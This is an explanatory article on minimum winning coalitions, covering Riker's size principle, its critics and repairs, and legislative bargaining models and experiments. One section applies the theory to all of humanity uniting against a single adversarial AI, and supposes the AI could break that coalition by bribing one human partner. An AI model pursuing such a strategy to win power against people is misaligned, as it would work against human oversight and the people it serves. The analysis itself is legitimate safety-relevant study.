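# Minimum winning coalitions and the incentives against all-inclusive coalitions

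## What a winning coalition is and why its size matters

A winning coalition is a set of players strong enough to impose its decision on everyone else. Examples are a parliamentary majority, a military alliance that can defeat all its enemies, and a bloc of shareholders with more than half the votes. The winners usually have something to divide, such as ministries or territory, and each extra member makes the other members' shares smaller. Members therefore have a reason to stop recruiting once they are strong enough to win. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker generalized this reasoning into the "size principle", the prediction that coalitions grow just large enough to win.

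The mathematics behind it goes back at least to 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern set out a theory of games with three or more players in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In the simplest such game, on their account, any two players gain by combining against the third. A version with round numbers can introduce nearly all the terms the subject needs.

### Three players and 100

Players A, B and C divide 100 by majority vote. Each has one vote, two votes pass a proposal, and a player outside the winning coalition gets nothing. A and B can therefore take the whole 100, which gives them 50 each if they split it evenly. If they let C in, an even split of the same 100 gives each player about 33. A and B don't need C's vote to win, and including C reduces each of their shares by about 17.

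The *characteristic function*, v(S), gives the value each coalition S can secure for itself. Here v is 0 for a player alone and 100 for any pair or for all three. The *value per member*, v(S) divided by the number of members |S|, is 0 for one player, 50 for a pair and about 33 for all three. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2014) point out in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* that the function does not specify how members share what they have won. Treating the value per member as each player's share assumes an even split, and the players may well divide the winnings differently.

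In the coalition of three, A, B and C are each a *surplus member*, meaning one whose departure would leave the coalition still winning, since any two of them are enough. The coalition has a *slack* of one, meaning it can lose one member and still win. A pair has no slack, so it stops winning if either partner leaves. *Coalition formation theories revisited* (Chua and Felsenthal, 2006) quotes an interview in which the game theorist Robert Aumann made the same observation about Israel's 120-seat parliament, where any party in a government with a bare majority of 61 can bring it down by leaving. So members of a small coalition get larger shares and more power to threaten each other.

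A player's power to switch partners affects how a coalition splits its gain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine rules that give most of a partnership's gain to the first partner, while the second could earn more by joining the third player, even though that partnership wins less in total. Suppose A gets 80 and B gets 20 when they win together, but B could get 30 by joining C. A would be wise to pass at least 10 to B, and passing 10 would still leave A with 70. A transfer from one player to another in return for joining, staying or voting is called a *side payment*.

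Side payments need not be money. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, reports that the game theorist Martin Shubik stressed this point when he refereed Riker's book for its publisher. Shubik also objected to Riker's counting threats as side payments, because he considered a threat part of a player's strategy.

The game also has a fixed total, so whatever some players gain, the others lose. It becomes a strict *zero-sum game* if each player first pays a third of the 100 into the pot. A winning pair then takes out 100 after paying in 67, a gain of 33, and the third player loses 33. All three together gain nothing. In every zero-sum game, a coalition wins what the players outside it lose, or v(S) = −v(everyone not in S). The *grand coalition*, which contains every player, is worth zero because nobody is left outside to lose.

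### Why every division can be overturned

A and B can reject an equal three-way split with C, vote themselves 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A a better deal. *Effective Coalitions and the Core*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example in which the players move from 50, 50 and 0 to 67 for A, 0 for B and 33 for C, which A and C both prefer. B now has nothing, and so has good reason to start bidding again.

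The chain can return to its starting point. Suppose A gets 60, B gets 40 and C gets 0. B and C both do better at (0, 60, 40), C and A both do better than that at (40, 0, 60), and A and B both do better again at the original (60, 40, 0). Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded such cycles as typical of social organisations, and as one of the main difficulties for any theory of them.

A division that no coalition could improve on by acting alone belongs to the *core* of the game. In this game the core is empty, and the proof takes a few lines. For a division to be safe from every pair, each pair must already hold at least the 100 that it could take for itself:

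A + B ≥ 100, A + C ≥ 100, B + C ≥ 100.

Adding the three conditions counts every player twice, so twice the total must be at least 300 and the total at least 150, but only 100 is available. Narahari (2012), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, does the same calculation with a prize of 300, where satisfying every pair would take 450. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, argues more briefly that among any three numbers that sum to one, some pair sums to less than one, and that pair can do better.

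Either of two changes to the game would make the core non-empty. The first is to require unanimity. According to *Coalitional games*, a set of lecture notes, a game in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing has a non-empty core exactly when some player belongs to every winning coalition and so holds a veto. If all three votes were necessary, each player would have a veto, and any division of the 100 would be in the core because no smaller group could get anything by leaving. The second change is to have the third member add to the total. If A, B and C together could secure 150 while a pair could still secure only 100, then 50 each would give every pair the 100 it could secure alone, and nobody would gain from leaving C out. Much of the theory of coalition size concerns whether real situations resemble the original game or one of these two variants.

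Players may still reach an agreement when the core is empty. Narahari, following the game theorist Roger Myerson, gives two reasons. Players may have signed agreements that they cannot break without their partners' consent. If agreements are not binding, a player may turn down a better offer for fear of ending up worse off in a later round. The core also does not determine which coalition forms. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied this problem for three-player games without side payments. He modelled coalition formation itself as a game and found that only a two-player coalition can form when the core is empty.

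Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a stable set of divisions instead of a single stable division. In the game with 100, the set has three members: 50 each for A and B, 50 each for A and C, and 50 each for B and C. No pair can upset one of these divisions by moving to another, because one of the two partners would still get 50 and so gain nothing. Every division outside the set leaves at least two players with less than 50, and those two can join up and take 50 each. A player therefore has to give a partner 50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that the alliances which do not form still have a "virtual" existence, since each partner's outside option determines how much the other must give them. They did not expect theory to predict which of the three pairs would form.

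### Minimal and minimum

A *minimal winning coalition* stops winning if any one member leaves. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) defines it equivalently as a winning coalition with no winning proper subsets. A *minimum winning coalition* is the smallest of all winning coalitions, by number of members or by combined weight. The two terms describe the same coalitions when players have equal strength, but they can differ when some players are stronger than others.

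The usual model for unequal players is a weighted majority game. *Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (2022) defines this as a game in which every player has a weight and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the example of a parliament whose four parties hold 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats. The parties have $100 million to divide, and a bill needs 51 votes to pass.

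| Parties in the coalition | Seats | Who could leave without defeat | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 25 | 70 | nobody | minimal; minimum by number |
| 45 + 15 | 60 | nobody | minimal; minimum by number |
| 25 + 15 + 15 | 55 | nobody | minimal; minimum by seats |
| 45 + 25 + 15 | 85 | the 25 or the 15, but not both | not minimal |
| all four | 100 | any one party | not minimal |

The coalitions in the first three rows are all minimal but differ in size, and which one is the minimum depends on whether one counts parties or seats. How many members a coalition can spare now also depends on which ones leave. The coalition of all four parties can lose two members and still win if the largest party stays, but not if the largest party is one of the two that leave. The core is empty here too, because no party has a veto. Jackson and colleagues note that if the largest party got $50 million and the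 others $16.67 million each, the two biggest could leave and split the money 75 to 25.

How the winners share determines whether counting members rather than weight makes a practical difference. Kalai considers three parties with 12, 38 and 49 votes in a parliament where 50 votes pass a law. Any two parties win and none wins alone, so this is the three-player game again, and the party with 49 votes has no more power than the party with 12. All three pairs are minimal, but only the pair with 12 and 38 votes is the minimum by weight.

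If partners bargain as A, B and C did, every pair splits the prize evenly and no pair has an advantage over the others. If partners instead share the prize in proportion to their votes, the party with 12 votes gets 24 per cent by joining the party with 38, but about 20 per cent by joining the party with 49. The party with 38 gets 76 per cent with the smallest party and about 44 per cent with the largest. The two smaller parties therefore prefer to join each other, leaving the largest in opposition.

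### The grand coalition and the all-human coalition

Both parliamentary examples treat a party as a single player, which *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* says requires absolute party discipline. Likewise, an AI system, even one that runs as many copies, is one player only insofar as it acts as a unit. Humanity does not act as a unit, so governments, companies and individuals are separate players, and some of them can win while others lose.

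If people faced a single adversarial AI that acted as a unit, and resisting it took nearly all of them, would the wish to share the gains among fewer people keep them from uniting? The answer matters to some hopeful arguments in AI safety, including the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people who hold most of the world's resources could copy whatever an AI does to gain influence.

A tempting short answer is that they would never unite, because a coalition of everyone is worth nothing. It rests on a confusion between two coalitions that people loosely call "grand". In the strict sense the grand coalition contains every player in the game, and an adversary that can win or lose is a player. The grand coalition would therefore include the AI. The coalition of every human party against the AI, the *all-human coalition*, is one player short of that, and it has an opponent to win from.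 In a zero-sum game it is worth exactly what the AI would lose by its victory. (Zero-sum is a simplification here, since a war could destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over, and a bargain might enlarge it.)

In the example with 100, adding one player can remove the incentive to expel C. Suppose A, B and C are people, the fourth player is an AI, and the people win the 100 only if all three stand together. They then get about 33 each, as in the original coalition of three, where A and B could raise their shares to 50 by expelling C. If they expel C now, their shares fall to zero, because two people cannot beat the AI. The all-human coalition has no surplus member, so it is a minimal winning coalition, even though it contains everyone whom A, B and C would ordinarily think of as "all of us".

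It can still break up if the AI needs only one human partner to win. The AI can then offer C 40, which is more than 33 and leaves 60 for itself. Game theorists call this an *apex game*, in which one strong player wins with any single partner and loses only if all the weak players unite. The parliament of 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats has the same structure.

A requirement of "nearly all" lies between these cases. Suppose that there are n people, that any m of them are enough to win, and that the prize is the same however many take part. Expelling the surplus members multiplies each remaining member's share by n/m. With three people and two needed, the factor is 1.5. With ten people and nine needed, it is about 1.11, so expelling the tenth person raises each remaining member's share from 10% to about 11.1% of the prize. But the nine would then lose the whole prize if one more person left.

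## Riker's size principle: the argument, the objections and the repairs

Riker stated his principle as both a theorem and a law in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* reproduces both versions. The theorem is that "only minimum winning coalitions occur" in zero-sum games with any number of players, provided that the rules permit side payments and that the players are rational and have perfect information. The law is that in social situations resembling these games, participants form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The law therefore predicts only the size that participants aim for, which may differ from the size of the coalition that forms.

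Riker defined "rational" more narrowly than the economists of his time did. He thought that defining it as choosing whatever one prefers was empty, because any choice would fit, so he assumed that a political actor wants to win. According to *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, he didn't need everyone to behave this way, only the people whom political institutions reward with success. His zero-sum assumption required that no decision be so harmful that the losers would rather quit the body than accept it. Shubik argued in his referee report that much of the analysis would hold in games that were not zero-sum. For most of the analysis, Riker also gave all players equal weight and required a winning coalition to have more than half of them.

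Leftwich and Laws (2012), in *Riker in the Tropics*, give practical reasons for leaders to stop recruiting once their coalition is large enough to win. Leaders have limited money, promises and favours to offer, and they waste whatever they use on an unneeded member. That member also takes a share of the spoils and may force the coalition to water down its policies. The idea of stopping at the minimum set Riker apart from the economist Anthony Downs, who assumed that parties try to win as many votes as possible.

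### Three shapes of the characteristic function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already put a limit on what a coalition can win in a symmetric zero-sum game, where a coalition's value depends only on its size. A player who stands alone against everyone else loses γ, and no player need ever lose more than that. So if a coalition contains p of the n players, the outsiders lose at most γ each, and the coalition wins at most (n − p)γ. This limit drops by γ with each recruit, because there is one fewer player to take from, and it reaches zero when everyone has joined.

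Riker also had a political reason for calling a grand coalition worthless. He imagined nineteenth-century politicians reasoning that an overwhelming majority contains many conflicting interests, and that a party that keeps two such interests can satisfy neither. They would therefore serve one and let the other leave.

Riker distinguished three ways the value of a winning coalition can change with size below the ceiling. It can fall throughout, rise to a peak and then fall, or stay level. With five players, a majority of three, and γ = 20, a coalition of four is worth 20, which is what the fifth player loses. A coalition of all five is worth 0, so only the value of a three-player coalition can vary.

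| Shape | Value of three | Value of four | Per member, three | Per member, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Level | 20 | 20 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Peaked, gentle rise | 18 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Peaked, steep rise | 12 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

Riker called a coalition unrealizable if its members would reject it for an alternative immediately available to them. If a coalition's value falls as it grows, each surplus member leaves less for the others, who keep expelling people until three remain. If the value stays the same whatever the size, expelling the fourth player means that three people share the same 20 instead of four.

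Peaked functions gave Riker more trouble, because his argument rules out coalitions larger than the peak but not, by itself, those between a bare majority and the peak. Whether three players want a fourth depends on the value per member. If three are worth 18 and a fourth adds 2, an even split gives each member 5 instead of 6, so the three do better without him. If three are worth 12 and a fourth adds 8, an even split raises each share from 4 to 5. Riker (1977), in *The Minimum Winning Coalition*, noted that he and Peter Ordeshook had described the argument about rising functions in their 1973 textbook as "organizational" rather than mathematical.

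The derivation as a whole is a long and sometimes opaque verbal discussion that falls short of a proof. Oskar Morgenstern, who read the manuscript for Princeton University Press in 1961, advised against publication. He wrote that even the outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps".

### What imperfect information does

Of Riker's assumptions, perfect information fitted politics worst, and he relaxed it with an example. A body has 101 players, and any 51 of them can win. Two blocs, S and T, have 48 loyal members each, and five single players, A to E, are uncommitted, so each bloc needs three of the five. Each bloc makes offers from a fund, and S has the larger one. A single player collects only if the bloc he joins wins. Neither bloc can observe what the single players are doing.

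A bloc that needs three more members to reach 51 can make offers to exactly three people or to four or five. With perfect information, three offers would be enough, and the coalition would stop at 51. Without perfect information, a single refusal among the three would leave the bloc short, so Riker concluded that leaders will approach more people than they need.

He argued this in words, but illustrative numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose each single player accepts an offer with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Three offers secure three acceptances 51 per cent of the time, four secure at least three 82 per cent of the time, and five do so 94 per cent of the time. *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"* raises the objection that a bloc could make better offers to only three players. To match four ordinary offers, the better ones would have to raise each player's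 chance of accepting from 80 to about 94 per cent. Whether that would be cheaper depends on how people respond to money, which Riker left open.

He generalized the example into a hypothesis, the "information effect", that when information is worse, leaders aim for larger coalitions and winning coalitions exceed the minimum more often. He used it to interpret "critical elections", the political scientist V. O. Key's term for periods when voters become unusually involved and form new alignments. He also used it against Downs, who had argued that both parties in a two-party system gain by being vague. Riker replied that a party that wants only a minimum majority has reason to be vague only on issues where it doesn't know what the relevant voters think.

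### The evidence from history and from votes

The information effect makes the law more believable but also harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any oversized coalition to uncertainty. Laakso (1972) used this defence in *Riker's 'Size Principle' and Its Application to Finnish Roll-Call Data*, a study of 450 votes in the Finnish parliament between 1964 and 1966. He compared the actual winning margin in each vote with the margin that the parties' seats would have produced under perfect discipline. The actual margin was usually smaller, which he counted in Riker's favour. One alliance pattern that broke the rule appeared in 11 votes, and Laakso suggested that its parties had kept a safety margin because they lacked information. His measure was also biased towards the principle. A large winning side has more members who can stay away or rebel than a small losing side, so its margin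 will tend to shrink whatever its members think about sharing the gains. Laakso conceded this for votes in which nearly all the parties were on the winning side.

Riker had seen the difficulty and looked for cases in which the leaders could not have doubted their coalition's size. If everyone belongs to a party, its leaders know that it is larger than it needs to be. They should then try hard to shrink it, and Riker accepted that the principle was false if they did not.

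Riker took his main example from American party history. The Federalist Party almost disappeared after the War of 1812, which left the Democratic-Republicans close to a grand coalition, and between 1816 and 1828 they split into factions. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he led, in Riker's words, a "relatively valueless coalition to which nearly everybody claimed to belong". Jackson drove some of its members out and picked fights with those who opposed him. Riker saw these episodes, some of which historians had treated as trivial or embarrassing, as the crucial steps in the revival of two-party politics. He gave similar accounts of the 1850s, when the Whigs collapsed and the Democrats fragmented, of the Republicans at the end of Reconstruction, and of the alliances that won total wars.

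This is weak evidence. *Hollow Victory* (Hardin 1976) called Riker's historical cases anecdotal. Riker concentrated on oversized coalitions that had shrunk, so his cases can't tell us how many oversized coalitions last. The Jackson story has further problems. The Democratic-Republicans had been oversized for more than a decade before Jackson became president. Riker also attributed to the politicians the belief that one party cannot serve two conflicting interests, but that belief would split a party over policy even if nobody in it cared how many people shared the rewards.

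The numbers fit the size principle better in the presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote, so 13 were enough to win. Riker credited John Quincy Adams with 9 states, Jackson with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 4 each. This is an apex game with Adams as the strong player. Adams and Clay formed an alliance with exactly 13 votes, and Clay became Secretary of State. But Clay's hostility to Jackson would explain the alliance equally well.

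Ordinary votes in the House fit the size principle badly. Hardin observed that more than a fifth of them were nearly unanimous, and he guessed from figures David Koehler had collected that the winning side averaged about 74 per cent. Koehler had read the same figures as support for Riker. Hardin was equally unconvinced by David Rohde's study of the Supreme Court, in which a "coalition" is the group of justices who sign an opinion. The raw data did not support the principle. Small coalitions became more common than chance would predict only after Rohde used his own judgement to exclude the cases that threatened the Court, in which the justices were unusually likely to be unanimous or nearly so.

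### Butterworth's bribe

Other critics challenged the theorem itself. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, pointed out that a member facing expulsion can pay to stay. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory* (2026), reconstructs the dispute from Butterworth's example, the falling function above, in which a coalition of three players is worth 30, a coalition of four is worth 20 and a coalition of five is worth 0.

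| Outcome | Players 1, 2 and 3, each | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coalition of four, even split | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| Coalition of three, even split | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| Coalition of four, with a bribe | 11 | −13 | −20 |

Suppose the first four players have formed a coalition and get 5 each. The first three could expel player 4 and raise their shares to 10, which would cut his payoff from 5 to −15. He therefore offers each of them 6 to let him stay. This leaves him with −13 instead of −15 and gives the others 11 each instead of 10. Any payoff for player 4 between −10 and −15 would make all four better off than the expulsion would. Player 5 is worse off, because he loses 20 alone instead of splitting a loss of 30 with player 4.

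Butterworth found that bribes also work when the value of a winning coalition stays the same as it adds members. He proposed a weaker rule than Riker's, the "maximum number of positive gainers" principle, which limits how many players can gain but not how many can join the coalition. In the example, three players gain in a coalition of four.

Riker (1971) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Comment on Butterworth*. He argued that payoffs of 11, 11 and 11 would make a three-player coalition worth 33, when under the rules of the game it is worth 30. This doesn't settle the matter, because 30 is what three players can secure without help, and a fourth player may choose to give them more. Riker had still noticed a weakness in the arrangement, since the three winners hold 3 more than they could defend alone and rely on a partner who is losing 13 to provide it.

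The excluded player can also try to break up the arrangement by recruiting two of the winners into a new coalition of three, as the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle observed in *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), a rejoinder to Butterworth. Player 5 is losing 20, so he gains from any such deal that gives each partner less than 25. He could offer them 12 each, more than the 11 they get now, and keep 6 for himself. But a loser facing an ordinary coalition of three can do much the same thing. This kind of instability counts against coalitions of every size, so it can't show that the smallest ones are special.

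### Shepsle's repair, and a shorter proof

Shepsle thought that Riker and Butterworth were talking past each other because neither had said what would make an outcome stable. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set. For Butterworth's game it contains the divisions

(10, 10, 10, x, −30 − x), with x anywhere from −20 to −10,

together with the same divisions for every other ordering of the players. Three players get 10 each, and the other two split a loss of 30 so that neither loses more than 20. Butterworth's division, with its payoffs of 11, is not in the set. But the stable set is only a list of payoffs, and it leaves open which players are allied. At the endpoint (10, 10, 10, −10, −20) the first four payoffs add up to 20, exactly what a coalition of four is worth, so such a coalition could have produced it.

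Shepsle therefore added a requirement that every coalition that forms must receive at least its value. Between the endpoints, the three winners and either loser together hold less than the 20 that a coalition of four is worth, so the requirement rules out coalitions of four except at the endpoints.

Shepsle dealt with the endpoints by borrowing from the "bargaining set", a solution concept that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published in 1964. One player objects to another by proposing a coalition that leaves the other out, gives the objector more and gives no partner less than before. The other player must answer with a coalition that leaves the objector out and matches any offer already made to the partners they are competing for. A division stands if every objection has an answer. Shepsle concluded that the endpoints fail this test and that the only divisions that pass are those in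 which three winners share their gain evenly and two losers share their loss evenly. He worked this out only for five players. Coalitions seem to move toward the minimum size, he wrote, but the forces that push them there "fail to keep them at that point".

In an unpublished 1975 comment, Richard McKelvey and Richard D. Smith found two technical faults in Shepsle's argument. Shepsle had treated the bargaining set as part of the stable set, which is correct only under certain conditions. He had also let players object to members of other coalitions, which departs from the standard definition, as he acknowledged in his notes. McKelvey and Smith still thought he was basically right, and they offered a much shorter argument.

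It rests on *coalitional rationality*, the condition that every group inside an existing coalition must receive at least what it could secure by itself. In Butterworth's coalition of four, each of the four possible trios must then hold at least 30. Adding up these conditions, as in the proof that the three-player game has an empty core, shows that the four players would need at least 40 in total. The coalition has only 20, so no division can satisfy the condition, whether or not anyone pays a bribe. With payoffs of 11, 11, 11 and −13, for example, two of the winners and player 4 hold 9 between them, but they could take 30 by throwing out the third winner. Because player 4 agreed to such poor terms, two of the players he is bribing would find him an attractive partner against the third.

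The argument extends to any symmetric game in which value per member falls as a winning coalition grows beyond the minimum. Let m be the smallest winning number. If a larger coalition S has p members, some m of them hold no more than m × v(S)/p between them. Those m players could form a coalition T of their own, and they would do better by it whenever

v(S)/|S| < v(T)/|T|.

In Butterworth's game, the condition is 20/4 < 30/3, or 5 < 10. McKelvey and Smith called it "decreasing returns to scale". Damiani's history reverses the inequality in a footnote, which would describe increasing returns, but explains it correctly in the text. A coalition's total value may rise with size, as in the gentle peaked case above, as long as it rises proportionally more slowly than the number of members. For "simple" games, in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing, McKelvey and Smith proved the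 slightly weaker result that a winning coalition is either minimal or contains members who would do just as well by staying out.

The mathematics is sound, but the proof assumes something close to what Riker set out to prove. Its premise, coalitional rationality, is that a coalition will not form if some of its members could do better as a smaller coalition. Aumann and Maschler imposed this condition in their early work on the bargaining set, and later work relaxed it. The condition applies only to groups inside a coalition. When three winners have 10 each and two losers have −15 each, two winners and a loser together hold 5 and could take 30 by forming their own coalition. The original division still satisfies the condition, because the loser is not in the winners' coalition. If the condition applied to every group of players, it would define the core, which is empty in this game, and no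 coalition of any size would survive. The proof therefore assumes that partners can exclude one another before outsiders can form a new coalition with some of them. Later bargaining models, such as the one that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, specify who may make offers and in what order.

### Where the principle holds

Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, followed Butterworth's reasoning and showed that minimum winning coalitions are the only ones to expect when the losers have no incentive to combine. In all other games of the symmetric kind that Riker studied, larger coalitions are possible. The losers in Butterworth's game have such an incentive, because a player who stands alone loses 20, so two separate losers would lose 40 in total, but two who combine lose only 30.

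Changing one number in Butterworth's game shows how this works. Suppose the two losers gain nothing by combining, so that together they lose 40 and the three winners gain 40. Expelling player 4 from a coalition of four now gains the others 20 instead of 10. Player 4 can no longer bribe them to keep him, because he would have to accept less than −20, and he can be sure of −20 without paying anyone.

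According to Hardin, Riker's argument guarantees minimum winning coalitions in a symmetric game if and only if every losing coalition is "flat", von Neumann and Morgenstern's term for a coalition whose members each get only what they could secure alone. (He excluded coalitions that are too small to win but large enough to block.) If they are all flat, a winning coalition of p members is worth (n − p)γ, the maximum that von Neumann and Morgenstern had calculated, where γ is the most that a player can be made to lose. If the other members would gain less than γ by expelling a surplus member, he may already be giving them more than they would gain, in which case they would lose by expelling him.

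The same formula applies when players divide a fixed prize by vote after each has paid a stake of γ into the pot, as in the game with 100. The p winners take out nγ after paying in pγ. In the altered version of Butterworth's game, which has five players and stakes of 20, three winners together gain 40, four gain 20 and five gain nothing. Riker's argument therefore works for symmetric games with this structure, where the losers forfeit their stakes and can't reduce the loss by acting together. Even then, a surplus member can stay if he takes no share of the prize, since keeping him costs the others nothing.

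Hardin called these games "supersymmetric" and extended the result to their asymmetric counterparts. Votes in the House often had large majorities, so he inferred that the House does not generally play a game of this kind, and he doubted that either Riker's principle or Butterworth's applies to large bodies. Riker and Ordeshook, by contrast, had expected Riker's principle to be most useful when there were very many players. Part of Riker's principle holds even without assuming that players can measure and transfer their gains. Koehler (1983) assumed only that players can rank outcomes, and found circumstances in which members have no reason to shrink an oversized coalition but none in which they have a reason to enlarge a winning one.

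Which games the principle holds in depends on whether a surplus member can pay the other members to keep him. If he can, the principle holds only where outsiders gain nothing by combining. If the others can always expel him, as McKelvey and Smith assumed, it holds in every symmetric game in which value per member falls as a coalition grows beyond the size needed to win.

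## Bargaining over a prize: theory and experiments

Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model describes a legislature that divides a sum of money under fixed rules about who may make an offer and when. It has since been the standard model for laboratory work on committees.

Marina Agranov sets out the rules in a survey, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020). A committee of n members has a prize to divide. One member, drawn at random with equal chances, proposes a division, and the committee votes on it. If at least q members, including the proposer, vote yes, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise, a new proposer is drawn in the same way, and this repeats until a proposal passes. Each failure multiplies the value of the prize by a discount factor δ, so at δ = 0.9 the prize loses a tenth of its remaining value each time, and at δ = 1 delay doesn't reduce it. Members care only about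 their own shares.

### The price of a vote

A member deciding how to vote compares his offer with his *continuation value*, which is what he expects to get if the proposal fails and bargaining continues. Suppose that all members play the same way and that nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, so bargaining starts afresh each round. If proposals always pass, the members divide the whole prize in the round they are in, and each expects 1/n of it because all are equally likely to end up in each position. A failure delays this by one round, so the continuation value is δ/n.

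A member therefore votes for anything that gives him at least δ/n. The proposer has his own vote and needs q − 1 others. They all cost the same, so he picks q − 1 members at random, pays each of them δ/n, gives everyone else nothing and keeps

1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

The proposer would rather do this than let the proposal fail, because failure would leave him with δ/n, and q shares of δ/n never add up to more than the prize. A member has a 1/n chance of being the proposer and a (q − 1)/n chance of being a partner who receives a share, and his expected share over both roles is 1/n, as the calculation assumed.

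With five members, a prize of 100 and δ = 1, each vote costs the proposer 20. Under majority rule he needs two more votes, so he pays 40 and keeps 60, and the other two members get nothing. Under unanimity he needs all four other votes, so he pays 80 and keeps 20, the same share as everyone else. If delay reduces the value of the prize, the proposer keeps more under both rules. At δ = 0.8 each vote costs 16, so he keeps 68 under majority rule and 36 under unanimity. Unanimity therefore brings everyone into the coalition, but it gives them equal shares only when delay doesn't reduce the prize's value.

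This model produces Riker's minimum winning coalition without assuming that a coalition loses value as it grows. The proposer would have to give a fourth member 20 and would gain nothing in return. Butterworth's player 4 paid to get back into the coalition because he faced a heavy loss outside it, but the excluded members here can't do the same because they stand to get zero and have nothing to pay with.

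When three players divide 100 in Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer keeps 67 and gives one partner 33, because a partner who refuses only goes back into the draw, where he can expect 33. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's account, a player had to give his partner 50, because the partner could turn to the third player instead. Squintani notes in *Models of Elections* that the proposer's advantage grows with the number of legislators. At δ = 1, the proposer gets (n + 1)/2 times as much as each partner, which is twice as much in a committee of three and 51 times as much in a committee of 101.

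### If members remember

All this assumes that members ignore the past, which game theorists call stationarity. Without it the model predicts almost nothing. According to *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a set of class notes, any division at all can be an equilibrium (an outcome that no player can improve on by changing his own strategy) if the committee has at least five members and

δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)).

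For five members this means a δ above 0.875, and for seven a δ above 0.75.

An all-inclusive coalition can last even under majority rule if members punish anyone who tries to exclude others. Suppose five members expect to share a prize of 100 equally, although three votes are enough to pass a proposal. If one of them proposes 60, 20, 20, 0 and 0, the others vote it down, and the next proposer gives him nothing and rewards those who refused his offer. Nobody therefore gains by trying to exclude anyone.

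The class notes raise two objections to equilibria of this kind. Members need a full record of who did what, which new legislators may not have. And members have only a weak reason to punish an offender if they would do equally well by not punishing him. Baron and Ehud Kalai defended the stationary equilibrium, arguing that it is the simplest and therefore the most likely. So the 60–20–20 division follows if members don't punish greedy proposals, and experiments can test whether they do.

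### When a larger coalition produces more

So far the prize has been the same whoever joins. Okada, in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, lets it depend on the members, as the characteristic function v(S) does. A randomly drawn player proposes a coalition and a division of its value, and the coalition forms if everyone in it accepts. When players are patient enough (δ close to 1), they agree at once on an equal division among all n of them if and only if value per member is highest for the full group:

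v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/|S| for every smaller coalition S.

Okada proved this in 1996. Chatterjee and his co-authors had reached the same condition in 1993 for a game with a fixed order of proposers, in which the first player to reject an offer makes the next one. McKelvey and Smith used this ratio to argue against oversized coalitions.

Okada's example shows how players can waste part of a prize. A player alone is worth nothing, any pair is worth 0.9 and all three together are worth 1. That is 0.45 per member for a pair and about 0.33 for all three. Whoever proposes offers one partner 0.3, keeps 0.6 and leaves the third player out, so 0.1 is wasted. All three would be better off with a division of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 than with 0.6, 0.3 and 0. But the third player would reject 0.04, because he can expect 0.3 if bargaining continues. The proposer would have to give him 0.3 to join, but he adds only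 0.1.

If a pair is worth w and all three players together are still worth 1, the same reasoning shows how large w must be before players start leaving someone out.

- If everyone expects the coalition of three to form, each player expects 1/3. A proposer who includes both of the others keeps 1/3, and one who buys a single partner keeps w − 1/3. Excluding someone pays once w is above 2/3, which is where a pair's value per member overtakes that of the full group.
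- If everyone expects pairs, each player expects w/3. A proposer then keeps 2w/3 with one partner and 1 − 2w/3 with two. Pairs are the better choice whenever w is above 3/4, the threshold that Okada gives.

When w is between 2/3 and 3/4, proposers include the third player only sometimes. At w = 0.7, for example, they include him in two out of three proposals if all players follow the same strategy.

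In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) also found that agreement can be delayed and that, in some games, wasteful small coalitions form whichever player goes first.

Okada then let players renegotiate. A pair that has formed can invite the third player in later, and if the talks fail the pair keeps what it has. The players now always reach the full coalition, since none of them wants to leave the last 0.1 unused. In the example, two patient players first form a pair and split its 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.3. All three then share the extra 0.1 evenly, which gives them about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. An all-inclusive coalition can therefore form even in a game that rewards exclusion, but the last player to join gets very little because the first two bargain from a stronger position.

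### What committees do in the laboratory

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, ran the first laboratory test of Baron and Ferejohn's model with no fixed last round. Under a closed rule, a five-member committee voted on a proposal as it stood. Under an open rule, a randomly chosen member could first amend it. They set up the game so that only minimum winning coalitions should form under either rule.

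Closed-rule committees agreed without delay and moved towards minimum winning coalitions as they gained experience. Open-rule committees took much longer, shared more equally and often included more people than they needed. Under both rules, proposers took more than their partners but, as Agranov's survey reports, far less than the model predicts, even after many games. Britz and Gersbach (2026) have since reworked the theory in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found that it implies longer delays and less equal divisions under the open rule than Baron and Ferejohn had thought. This fits the slow agreement in open-rule committees but makes their equal sharing even harder to explain.

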